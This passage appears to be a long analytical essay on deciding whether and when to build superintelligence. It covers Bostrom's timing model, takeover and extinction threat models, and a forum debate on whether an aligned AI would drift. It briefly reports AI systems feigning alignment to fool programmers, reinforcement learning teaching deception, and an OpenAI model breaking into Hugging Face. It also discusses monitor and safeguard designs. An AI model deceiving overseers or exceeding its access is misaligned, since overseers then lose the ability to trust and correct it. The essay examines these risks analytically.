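The town would accept both products under the marginal test and refuse both under the limit. Only the comparative standard distinguishes between them, and here it leads to the better decision. Refusing the robots keeps deaths at 95, within the limit of 100, but refusing the stove because of that limit keeps deaths at 300, three times the limit.

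The robots are the simpler case. They would add eight deaths per million when the limit leaves room for only five, so the town should refuse them unless their maker can prevent at least three deaths per million elsewhere on the streets. Even then, deaths would be higher than before, so supporters would still have to show that the robots' benefits justify the increase. The town also has to decide whether it is fair for the first company to apply to use up the remaining room.

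A strict limit on the stove would defeat its own purpose. Limits work well when stopping an activity removes the danger, as closing a dangerous factory does, but the fumes were there before the new stove and will remain without it. HSE allows an activity in the unacceptable band to continue for exceptional reasons, and halving the number of deaths may well be one. The town could approve the stove for a few years and require its maker to keep improving it. ALARP would still apply, so the maker could not settle for 150 deaths if a £20 valve would reduce them to 120.

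This exception is open to abuse, because any company whose product breaks a limit has a reason to claim that it is in the stove maker's position. A developer makes the same argument when it builds dangerous AI on the ground that less careful rivals would otherwise lead the field, but its critics think its case is more like that of the delivery robots. The town should therefore make the company prove three things before allowing the exception: that the 300 deaths are real and the company did not cause them, that the fall to 150 is too large to be explained by errors in the estimates, and that no available product would do better. If another stove would reduce deaths to 90, the town should choose that stove under both the limit and the comparison.

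## Irreversible harm and the option of waiting

A town that approves a new stove for a few years can withdraw its approval if the fumes turn out worse than promised. Engineers studied the injuries that early air bags caused and made those injuries rarer. In cases like these, people suffer from a mistake and then correct it. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction, or a lesser disaster that left the survivors unable to change course.

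### When nobody can try again

Repeated attempts can make up for poor methods. A method that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rests much of *AGI Ruin* (2022) on the difference between having many attempts and having one. He thinks that scientists with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. But he expects that the first sufficiently powerful misaligned system will kill everyone, so they will get only one try.

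Researchers can learn from weaker systems before that. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks many faults will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. For example, a system may need to be very capable before it can fool its programmers by acting aligned, so testers who find no such deception in a weak system have learned little about a strong one.

Surviving a danger once is also not enough if it comes back every year. If the yearly risk is p, the risk over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% cuts the risk over a century from 63% to 39%, and the risk over 500 years from 99% to 92%. Anybody who demands permanent safety will reject both levels, because disaster is almost certain eventually if the yearly risk never falls, even though halving it makes surviving the first century much more likely.

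People can also use that century to reduce the risk further. If a yearly risk of 0.5% fell by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 5%. But the risk from a superintelligence may not keep falling like this. Some people argue that even an aligned system would drift away from what humans need.

### How well aligned is well enough

Yudkowsky asks for much less than perfect safety. He would accept a powerful AGI that did something very useful for humanity and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He writes, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." Pointing out that nothing is perfectly safe therefore does not answer his argument.

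He still expects failure, because developers have to train a system while it is too weak to kill anyone, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where it could. Keeping the system weak doesn't help, because somebody else will soon build a stronger one. The first aligned system must therefore be powerful enough to stop the others, and such a system is dangerous if anything is wrong with it. His low bar also depends on this baseline, since a 50% chance of killing a billion people is an improvement only if everyone would otherwise almost certainly die.

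David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, lowers the standard in another way. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* holds that developers can deal with the urgent danger by specifying which harmful outcomes an AI must avoid, without specifying everything that would make the future good. He reasons that safety only requires the absence of active harm, which he hopes is easier to define than human values as a whole. A zookeeper similarly needs to know much less to keep an orangutan alive than to give it the best possible life. But defining harm doesn't make an AI avoid it, and Yudkowsky's main worry is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey even the instruction not to kill everyone. The hypothesis could therefore be true without changing his forecast.

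Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that luck and imperfect precautions might be enough to avoid an AI takeover, just as a mosquito net full of holes may still prevent malaria. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover at more than 10% even if efforts to prevent one stopped growing. Systems that learn mostly from human writing may pick up a human idea of what their supervisors want. Simple checks, such as training some AIs to point out dangers in others, may also work on systems that are only about as capable as people. Developers could then run many copies of the safe systems to do safety research and watch for unsafe ones.

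Karnofsky thought it equally plausible that alignment would be extremely hard. One of his grounds for hope was that developers in 2023 still made little use of reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to deceive whoever rewards it. He guessed that they would use it more. OpenAI now wants safety documentation specifically for its large reinforcement learning runs, so that ground for hope has weakened.

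Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, defines alignment in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* as "robust reasonable compliance". An aligned system doesn't have to love humanity, but it follows its written rules where they are clear and elsewhere does what an ordinary jury would find reasonable, even when somebody is trying to trick it. Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to achieve this reliably, but he thinks humanity could survive some failures, because the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to others. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. One misaligned superintelligence might do limited damage if aligned ones had far more computing power to defend against it.

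That argument works only if there are several superintelligences and most of them are aligned. Barak concedes that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. He also acknowledges that intelligence may help attackers more than defenders, though he expects very large attacks to become disproportionately difficult.

Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be one decisive moment. Barak expects gradual progress, with future systems similar enough to current ones for today's lessons to apply. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, so companies can still learn from failures. But Yudkowsky never denied that people would survive the failures of weaker systems, so the incident doesn't show whether they will survive the failure of a stronger one.

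### Delay as a third option

A comparison between building superintelligence now and never building it leaves out the option of building it later. Suppose that building it now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that ten more years of research would reduce this to 10%. Suppose also that a superintelligence that works as intended would end all other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered plagues. If those threats carry a total extinction risk of h each year until it is built, the risk of extinction from waiting ten years and then building it is 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰ × 0.9.

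| Yearly risk from other dangers | Build now | Build in ten years | Never build (risk over a century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 11.8% | 18.1% |
| 2% | 20% | 26.5% | 86.7% |

If the other dangers are small, someone who considers only "now" and "never" will choose "never" and miss the safer option of waiting. Waiting is worse than building now if the other dangers carry a risk of more than about 1.2% a year.

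Waiting makes sense for roughly as long as each extra year reduces the risk of building by more than the other dangers during that year add. Here, research reduces the risk by an average of one percentage point a year. If ten years of research lowered the risk only from 20% to 19%, waiting would be worse than building now even with other dangers at 0.2% a year, because the total risk would be 20.6%.

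Waiting can also help when it doesn't make the system any safer. Suppose the 20% risk reflects ignorance about the design, which is equally likely to be sound, with no risk, or flawed, with a 40% risk. Suppose also that researchers will know which it is after ten years, and that other dangers carry a risk of 0.2% a year. If people wait ten years, then build only if the design is sound and otherwise never build, the total risk over the century is about 10%. If they wait ten years and build regardless, it is 21.6%. The whole benefit of waiting, which economists call *option value*, comes from being able to act on what researchers learn, which is no longer possible once the system is built.

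### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies a similar calculation to the people alive today. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people already die each day and everyone else will die eventually. He therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, not to Russian roulette. He also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

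His simplest version does compare "now" with "never". It gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when:

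(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure assumes it can stop ageing. If it could add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of delay. In this version, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is:

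t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of the results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
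| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short delay is enough if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

Bostrom also tried versions in which people value distant years less, expect a better life after the launch, or care less about each extra year the more they have. He finds that the general pattern holds, though individual results change a great deal. For an initial risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the justified wait from 14 years to 76. Even the cautious versions justify large gambles. In one that combines all three changes, people who face an 80% risk falling by 10% a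 year should launch after 12.5 years, when the risk of extinction is still 21%.

A further version divides the wait into two phases, before and after AGI exists. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists but before wide deployment, because researchers can then study the actual system. A few months of delay at that point could be worth more than years beforehand. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly.

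He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a single test barely distinguishes them. Repeated tests still help if people act on the results. In one scenario, testing reduced the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and added a year and a half of waiting. In another, it brought the average launch forward by two years, at a slightly higher risk. With testing, people launch when the evidence is good enough instead of picking a date in advance.

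### Whose lives count

Bostrom's results follow largely from his decision to count only people who are alive now. If ten years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and other threats to humanity's survival carry a risk of 0.2% a year, waiting lowers the total risk of extinction from 20% to 11.8%. But waiting is worse for the average living person once ordinary deaths also count. At Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year, that person has about a 30% chance of missing the benefits by waiting, compared with 20% by building now.

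This method gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths of the people in it. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be worthwhile under the simple model, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Most people would be horrified by such a launch. The model scores it the same as a 97% risk of killing everyone, even though the 3% could rebuild and extinction would probably leave nobody to do so.

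Earlier work that considered humanity as a whole justified much smaller risks. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks, so safety techniques that make a launch more attractive to them may not always reduce the danger.

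Several critics object to Bostrom's choice of whom to count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want beyond their own well-being. Bostrom acknowledges that old people care about their grandchildren, but argues that young people also care about their grandparents, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. This argument doesn't cover people who care about those not yet born, as Haggstrom says he does. Haggstrom also thinks that most people would refuse to risk extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, though he cites no survey.

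His other complaint is about consent. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but his analysis shows why it matters. He finds that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, so any date imposes a risk on some people for the benefit of others. A majority vote would not remove that conflict, but it would stop a few developers from settling it alone.

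In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. The critic was confident that politicians would call this a catastrophe, though it need not shorten any living person's life. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than all possible future people, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. Another participant cited a survey in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also disputes that risks to human existence carry extraordinary moral weight.

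Readers can easily overlook Bostrom's conditions. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under a heading that included the words "we should go for it". In the paper on his own website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum copy he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits better because the result depends on guesses about ageing and the risk of catastrophe.

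### What else happens during a pause

In the formula, one decision-maker picks a date and everybody keeps to it. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ends. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

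A leading developer that pauses alone avoids many of these problems, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom notes that the leaders are only months ahead, so such a pause would be short. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was a pause of this kind, and it did not bind any other company.

Suppose a careful developer waits ten years to cut the risk that its system kills everyone from 20% to 10%, while other dangers add a risk of 0.2% a year. If there is a 50% chance that a careless competitor launches first, with a 30% risk of killing everyone, the total risk is about 21.6%, which is worse than if the careful developer had launched immediately. Waiting reduces the total risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 42%. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it says that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the world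 less safe. This reasoning supports going ahead only while competitors can't agree to wait, so it is also a reason to seek such an agreement. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Acting on guessed probabilities

Every figure for the risk from a superintelligence is a guess, and the wait that Bostrom's formula justifies depends heavily on that guess. If the risk falls by 10% a year, an initial risk of 20% justifies waiting eight months, and one of 50% justifies waiting more than nine years. Informed people's estimates of the initial risk differ by more than the gap between those two figures.

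The two possible mistakes are not equally costly, even if only living people count. The following figures come from putting the wrong guess into Bostrom's formula:

| True initial risk | Guess | Life expectancy at the best date | Life expectancy after acting on the guess | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20%, so launch too early | 910 years | 736 years | 174 years |
| 20% | 50%, so launch too late | 1,121 years | 1,033 years | 88 years |

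Launching too early is about twice as bad as launching too late. Somebody who thought the two risks equally likely should therefore wait about six years, much closer to the nine years than to the eight months. Expected value is enough to justify some caution under uncertainty here, without a separate precautionary principle.

Developers have another reason for caution when several of them can launch. Suppose the true risk is 20% and five developers estimate it at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer that estimates 10% is the most likely to launch first. A developer that is willing to launch when others hold back should therefore treat this as a sign that it may have underestimated the risk.

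The weight given to future people causes a bigger problem, because it can dominate the calculation. Haggstrom quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in extinction risk of one millionth of one percentage point at no less than a hundred million lives. About 62 million people die each year. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, that valuation would justify a year's delay for a reduction in risk far too small to measure. If only living people count, a 97% risk of extinction can be acceptable. Better estimates of the danger can't resolve this difference, because it comes from a moral disagreement about who counts.

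Some people would try to avoid the worst possible outcome here instead of maximizing expected value. That rule doesn't decide the matter either, since everyone could die in a launch or in a plague while waiting. Delay also causes irreversible harm, because nobody can bring back a person who died the year before a cure. But people who wait can usually still build a superintelligence later, whereas they may be unable to stop one they have already launched. Caution is easier to justify when it preserves the option of building later than when it means a permanent ban.

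When the probabilities are this uncertain, it helps to ask how high one of them would have to be to change the decision. In the ten-year case, waiting is the better choice if other threats to humanity's survival carry a risk below about 1.2% a year. Natural risks are almost certainly far below that level, because at 1.2% a year humanity would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of surviving even a thousand years, and it has survived far longer. Anyone who argues for building at once to protect humanity's survival therefore has to show that new technologies have made the world much more dangerous, that research would do little to make the launch safer, or that a less careful developer would probably launch first.

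## The guardian angel argument for aligned superintelligence

People who calculate the best time to launch a superintelligence usually assume that a successful launch ends the danger, because an aligned system would protect everyone from then on. Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argue instead that even an aligned superintelligence would eventually destroy the people it set out to protect.

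Commenting on Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Dakara made the *guardian argument* that a powerful, well-meaning protector is worth having even though it can't prevent every harm. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist whose ideas underlie the opposing theory, answered him. Much of their exchange concerns the word "enough" in the title. "Not enough" can mean that an aligned system would fail to prevent some harm, or that people would be better off without it.

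### Substrate needs convergence

Petillo was summarising a theory known as *substrate needs convergence*. A substrate is what something consists of, which for a computer is mostly silicon and metal and for a person is living tissue. According to the theory, self-sustaining AI will in time change its surroundings to suit machines and make them unliveable for humans, even if it starts out aligned. The argument has eight premises and a conclusion:

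1. No system can perfectly sense, model or influence the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some parts of the superintelligence will come to favour growth more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over the parts that serve its original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against this constant selection takes more control than any system can have.
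6. Over time, the parts that serve their own needs most efficiently replace the others.
7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The superintelligence will therefore expand until it destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever goals it started with.

In the theory, a superintelligence is a population of components, some of which last longer or spread further than others. Petillo remarks in *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian* that people often picture a very clever robot instead, one that might fly off into space and leave humanity alone. Learned code, new hardware or new connections between old parts can make the components vary. Petillo compares the growth-oriented parts to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but a few resist it and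 kill the patient.

The machines could kill people without hating them. Silicon wafer factories use chemicals and temperatures that would kill a person, so a planet that suited those factories perfectly could be deadly to humans.

The theory has a narrower scope than its conclusion suggests. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the subject, applies it to AI systems that can form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. It claims that such a system cannot, even in principle, be compatible with biological life. The theory would not cover an AI that depended on human technicians to replace its chips.

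Petillo did not say whether he believed the theory. He wanted to show that it was plausible, and pointed out that showing that it was likely, or proving it, would take much stronger support.

### The disputed fifth premise

One of the first commenters called the fifth premise the main crux, and others agreed. Several objections to other premises also lead back to it. For example, Dakara objected to the seventh premise, arguing that incompatible needs matter only if machines and people live close together. Petillo replied that keeping them apart would require constant vigilance, which again raises the question of how much control is possible.

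Petillo supports the fifth premise with two examples from physics. A gas in a closed container has a predictable pressure, even though its atoms move chaotically, because their movements average out. Three bodies that orbit one another are much harder to predict, because a tiny error in their estimated starting positions grows exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence will soon be wrong about the effects of its actions.

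But control doesn't always require long-range prediction. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will lean in a minute, but can keep it up by correcting each small tilt. So unpredictability alone isn't enough for the fifth premise, which also requires errors that the superintelligence fails to notice, can't correct in time, or can't correct because they have changed the part of it that makes corrections.

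A critic made a similar point about engineers, who run complicated systems with low failure rates and use backups to cancel out small errors. A supporter of the theory cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, after two earlier disasters had given the company strong reason to tighten its controls. The case shows that small oversights can combine into a serious failure, but not that such failures must accumulate until no airliner can fly safely, which is closer to the theory's claim about a superintelligence.

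In his follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, Petillo argues that comparisons with engineering miss the kind of error he has in mind. Aircraft engineers have been fairly successful at preventing crashes, which is control over whether a machine does its job. They have made much less effort to control how jet travel changes society, or how those changes influence the aircraft people build next. The plough increased the food supply, but it also contributed to dense populations, powerful elites and large-scale war, and these created demand for further inventions. A superintelligence would have to manage these wider effects across the whole world, including their effects on itself.

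*Lenses of Control* describes evolution as pulling an aligned system away from its goals more strongly than the system could pull itself back by noticing and correcting bad side effects. The reason it gives is that evolution acts on every part of the system all the time and exploits any flaw.

Evolution searches blindly, but by trying many variations it can find and exploit a flaw unless somebody repairs it first. The truth of the fifth premise therefore depends largely on whether flaws appear faster than the system can find and repair them.

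*Lenses of Control* doesn't measure either speed. Petillo writes that its central idea requires no new data or logical arguments, only a different way of looking at familiar facts. That is a reason to look for this kind of error, but it doesn't show how common it would be.

When a reader asked for the proof of the fifth premise, a supporter doubted that outsiders would recognise it as a proof and said that explaining the argument had taken several long calls, even with patient listeners. Petillo later acknowledged that the claim about complexity outrunning control rested on mathematics he didn't understand well enough to write about. The premise may still be true, but people who can't check a proof have no reason to treat it as established.

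### What a guardian angel could do

Dakara began by supposing that somebody has built an aligned superintelligence, whose goal is to act in humanity's best interests for as long as possible. He compared it to a powerful guardian angel. Someone with such an angel could reasonably expect a better life than someone without one, even if the angel couldn't foresee everything.

He then distinguished two ways the guardian could fail. It could be unable to protect people from something it hadn't expected, or become unwilling to protect them because its values had changed.

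His example of inability is a bioterrorist who escapes the guardian's notice and kills everyone. This would be a catastrophe, but the terrorist would have had an easier task without the guardian. By the comparative standard, a danger that would have existed anyway counts against the guardian only if the guardian makes it worse.

If the guardian leads people to neglect their own defences and then stops helping, it could leave them worse off than if they had never had a guardian. Suppose terrorists attempt 100 attacks. Human defences alone would stop half of them, so 50 would succeed. If a guardian stops 90 and human defences stop half of the remaining ten, only five succeed. If people let their own defences lapse, ten succeed, which is still far fewer than 50. But if the guardian then stops helping, all 100 succeed.

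Dakara suggested that the guardian could build several kinds of safeguard to prevent its values from changing. "Protectors" would keep its values fixed. "Monitors" would watch the protectors and one another, and would vote on repairs whenever they found a fault. "Blackmailers" would shut the system down if it harmed people. He also imagined 100 layers of defence, in which any faulty layer would be replaced before the others could fail.

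The layers would help much less if they could all fail together, as safety valves can in a fire. The same superintelligence would design them all. If there were a 1% chance that it had built the same hidden flaw into every layer, adding a thousand more layers with that flaw would not reduce the risk. Dakara suggested making the monitors different from one another, which is the right remedy, though only a partial one.

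He also argued that the safeguards don't have to last forever. If humanity would die out in 50 years without alignment and in 10¹² years with it, he wrote, alignment is "enough" to achieve a better outcome. The guardian might spend only 20 years on Earth, hand over technology that helps humanity survive, and then destroy itself.

The 50 years and the 10¹² years are invented, so they only illustrate what "enough" could mean. The baseline is also ambiguous, because "without alignment" could describe a world with a misaligned superintelligence or a world with no superintelligence. An aligned system could easily be better than a misaligned one and still be worse than none, and Landry disputes the comparison with none. Elsewhere, Dakara does compare the guardian with a world where nobody builds one.

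Refusing the guardian's help could have unforeseen consequences too. Dakara imagined pirates who destroy the Earth while hunting a guardian angel, and worshippers who travel to see the angel and destroy the Earth in anger because humanity sent it away. Both stories are deliberately far-fetched, and together they rebut the bare objection that something unknown might go wrong. They don't rebut a specific account of how accepting help would lead to disaster, because a specific mechanism can make one choice more dangerous than the other.

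Dakara also said that the theory's reasoning applies to people, who can't foresee all the effects of their actions either. In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo replies that humans depend on the living world and so have a lasting reason to preserve it, whereas silicon machines don't. This difference is real, but it doesn't make a world without superintelligence safe, because people can ruin what they depend on, as Petillo accepts. Dakara suggested that an AI could deliberately make its own survival depend on humanity's.

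### Landry's two answers

Landry answered no to the question "Is alignment enough?" He argued that an aligned superintelligence could not prevent every kind of critical harm to humans. He also argued that worse harm would become more probable the longer the system ran, and that alignment would not even slow this increase. He concluded that humanity would "for sure, eventually" be worse off with a superintelligence than without one.

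Dakara called the first answer trivial, and the criticism is fair. Almost nothing anyone could build would prevent all significant harm, so it is unsurprising that an aligned superintelligence wouldn't either.

Landry replied that a single mistake by such a powerful system could cause human extinction, which is not trivial. However, the size of the harm doesn't make the standard more useful. If humans could die out with or without the guardian, they still need to know whether having it makes extinction more or less likely.

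He had a stronger point when he asked whether the superintelligence could prevent the critical harms that result from *its own existence*. This is a demand to cause no harm, and not building the system meets it, at least for harm by that system. Dakara's worshippers show that a refusal can also cause harm, but not that the two choices are equally dangerous.

The charge of triviality doesn't apply to Landry's second answer, that "people will be worse off with it than without it." That answer compares two options, and if it is true, the guardian fails by Dakara's own standard. Dakara asked whether the theory covered aligned systems as well as misaligned ones, and Landry's "for sure" applied to both. The dispute here is factual, and Landry has to show that the guardian would add more danger than it removed.

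His most vivid attempt is a comparison with a nuclear bomb, which couldn't contain its own explosion merely because it "wants to". But a bomb has no means of containing its explosion, while Dakara's guardian would have many safeguards. Engineers usually manage to contain the energy in a nuclear reactor, so the comparison works only if a superintelligence is more like the bomb than the reactor, which the fifth premise was supposed to establish.

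Landry also objected that the guardian argument relied on too many assumptions. There might be several superintelligences, and one might refuse to destroy itself after 20 years. Parts of a single system might also try to survive. Dakara answered that the first superintelligence would stop anyone from building others and could remove its own separate parts. Landry compared this to a fairy tale in which a white knight always saves the day, and doubted that a complex learning machine could exist without parts.

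Every extra assumption weakens a case. If the guardian's success required five independent things, each 90% likely, it would have a 59% chance of succeeding. But the same arithmetic applies to the theory. If its eight premises were independent and each 90% likely, there would be a 43% chance that all of them were true.

### What undecidability does and doesn't rule out

Landry argued on mathematical grounds that nobody could rely on a guardian. He wrote that no program can determine, even approximately, whether an arbitrary other program has some abstract property. Alignment is a property of a program, so in his view neither people nor the superintelligence could establish that the superintelligence would stay aligned.

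This claim rests on a 1953 result by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice about properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints the word "no". No single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

No checker can always predict correctly whether a program will print "no". Suppose one could. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program prints "no" if the checker predicts that it never will, and stops without printing anything if the checker predicts that it will. Either way the checker is wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

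The trap works because the checker must handle *every* program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program. Anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is to print "yes" can prove that it will never print "no". Engineers can also design larger programs so that such proofs are possible, and refuse to run any program that lacks one.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, discusses an earlier paper that used similar reasoning and traces that paper's core argument to Rice. Many popular summaries took the paper to show that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. CSER concluded that the argument doesn't show this. If it did, it would also undermine formal verification, the established practice of proving that a program meets its specification.

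Landry anticipated part of the objection, saying that a superintelligence counts as the general case because nobody can predict what it will learn. But a learning program is still a particular program, and some facts about it can hold whatever it learns. For example, a heater might learn when people come home and have a separate switch that cuts the power at 25 degrees. Nobody can predict the heater's schedule, but if the switch works, the heater can't keep heating a room that has reached 25 degrees.

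The reply removes Landry's mathematical shortcut, but it doesn't supply the proof a guardian would need. "Keeps the Earth liveable for the next 300 years" is much harder to define than "cuts the power at 25 degrees", and whether a system does so depends on the physical world as well as its code. A comment under *The Control Problem*, one of the essays Petillo summarised, acknowledges that Landry's answers about Rice's theorem need more explanation.

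Dakara suggested that the guardian could ask expert hackers to attack copies of its defences and could run 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each, though he did not claim that anyone would have a proof. If none of the simulations ended in failure, statisticians could say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate was below about 0.03%. The real rate could still be far higher if the simulations left out a process that causes failure, because all 10,000 would have the same omission.

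### The cancer vaccine

Dakara compared rejecting the guardian to throwing away a cancer vaccine. Just before its release, someone objects that the vaccine might have an unknown property that leads to disaster, since nobody has ever injected it. He expected readers to agree that researchers should release the vaccine anyway.

Landry objected that the vaccine is made of the same kind of material as the body it treats, while a superintelligence is not. Dakara then proposed a hypothetical inorganic vaccine that researchers had tested for 150 years without finding side effects in recipients, their children or their grandchildren. Dakara asked whether Landry would reject this vaccine merely because of what it was made of.

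This is a good answer to the idea that a different substrate is enough to condemn something. Landry accepted that such a test would probably be enough for effects that grow steadily, but not for the exponential growth he expects from a superintelligence. He added that companies have a financial reason not to look hard for unfamiliar side effects.

His objection is clearer with invented numbers. Suppose a side effect at first harms one recipient in a billion, and its frequency doubles every ten years. After 150 years it harms about one in 30,000, which researchers could easily miss or attribute to something else. After another 150 years it harms everyone. A long, clean record is therefore weak evidence against a danger that grows this way.

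Dakara replied that a vaccine could also cause a disaster if most of the population took it before an overlooked effect appeared. He was right that vaccines aren't limited to small harms, so the difference between the two cases is less sharp than Landry suggested. Landry would also have to show that the harm from a superintelligence grows exponentially, and how fast, because exponential growth would be alarming if the harm doubled every ten years but not if it doubled every million.

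The vaccine's 150 years of evidence are a bigger problem for the guardian argument. If a vaccine turns out to be deadly in a trial, the control group survives, but nobody could test a world-governing superintelligence on only part of humanity. Landry likewise pointed out that nobody had ever tried this interface between machines and living things, so there was nothing to learn from until the danger had arrived.

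### Assuming that the guardian is aligned

Landry complained that Dakara had assumed the answer by starting with an aligned superintelligence. He compared this to assuming that a loving, all-powerful God exists, and said that putting a sticker on a box doesn't change what is inside. Dakara replied that asking whether alignment is enough requires supposing that the system is aligned. Likewise, you can ask how long you would survive on the Moon without predicting that you will go there.

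Dakara is right to start by assuming that the superintelligence is aligned. Petillo made the same assumption for the same reason. He wrote that a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone anyway, so the theory is mainly of interest for a system that would otherwise be safe. But assuming that the system is aligned on its first day doesn't settle whether it will still be aligned 300 years later.

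Calling an aligned superintelligence a guardian angel can settle the question unfairly, because people assume that an angel stays good and that its presence does no damage. The theory denies that either is true of a superintelligence. Dakara addressed the first assumption when he discussed changes in values, but "life goes better with an angel" convinces only listeners who already accept both.

The same misunderstanding had come up earlier. Another commenter imagined a villager who loves his neighbours, is bitten by a werewolf, and kills himself when he learns that he will turn into a monster and kill them all. An aligned superintelligence that found the theory to be true would presumably shut itself down for the same reason. Landry asked how this was not "assuming what you want to prove". A third participant suggested that one of them was using "alignment" to mean consistency with the goals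 the developers had specified, while the other meant care for humans that held up in every situation.

The villager's example is a stronger reply to the theory than Landry allowed. If people can discover that alignment won't last, an aligned superintelligence could probably discover it too, and would have a reason to act while it still cared. Petillo thought the timing would matter. A system still inside a laboratory could persuade its operators not to build others, but if it already ran much of the world, shutting down might give an advantage to the parts that were hardest to shut down.

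### A formula without a baseline

During the discussion, Petillo offered a formula for the disagreement, which also appears in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here *y* is the AI's impact on the world, with positive numbers for good effects, and *x* is its capability. The exponent *a* describes how fast the power of its control system grows with capability, and *b* how fast the number of things it must control grows. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the formula becomes y = x − x²:

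| Capability (x) | Impact (y) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 |

The impact is highest at a capability of 0.5, falls to zero at 1, and becomes increasingly harmful above 1. Whenever *b* is larger than *a*, the impact is positive only at capabilities below 1.

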